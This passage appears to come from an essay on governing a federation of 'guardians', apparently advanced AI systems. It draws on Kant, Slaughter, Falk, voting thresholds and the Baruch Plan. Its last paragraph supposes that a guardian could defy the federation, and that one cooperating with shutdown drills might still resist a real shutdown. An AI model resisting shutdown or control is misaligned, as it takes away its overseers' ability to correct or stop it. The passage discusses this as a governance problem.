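A federation can be united in some respects and divided in others, so a yes or no answer leaves out a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes several intermediate arrangements between states. Immanuel Kant's ideal was a world republic, but he proposed a voluntary federation of free states as more realistic. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter prefers networks of officials who share information and help one another enforce the law, with no coercive authority above them.

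Richard Falk, a scholar of international law, says a full world government would need at least four things: compulsory settlement of disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with powers of enforcement, and some central leadership. Guardians could have some of these without the others. For example, they might accept binding rulings about dangerous laboratories but have no common leader.

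Designers could describe the degree of unity more exactly by stating how many members it takes to force an action, block one or change the rules. In a federation of seven guardians, for example, any four might be able to force or block the closure of a laboratory. If an amendment takes five guardians and the approval of an elected human assembly, three guardians can block a change, and even all seven need the assembly's approval to make one. The federation might still be a singleton, since Bostrom allows a singleton's inhabitants to decide its goals, but people would have a say in its rules as long as the guardians obeyed those rules.

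Limiting the federation to a few subjects would not necessarily make it easier to create. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have removed the veto in the UN Security Council only for action against suspected violators. Craig argues that Stalin would never have accepted this, because the Soviet Union had already begun an atomic project and could have faced punishment it was unable to veto. American leaders were also unwilling to take risks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough. The plan covered only one subject, but both countries were less willing to be overruled on that subject than on any other. Governments may be just as unwilling to be overruled on matters involving their guardians.

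Degrees are also less useful when a guardian defies the federation, because the others either can stop it in time or cannot. The guardians could practise by taking turns shutting each other down for a day, but one that cooperated with the exercise might still resist a real attempt.
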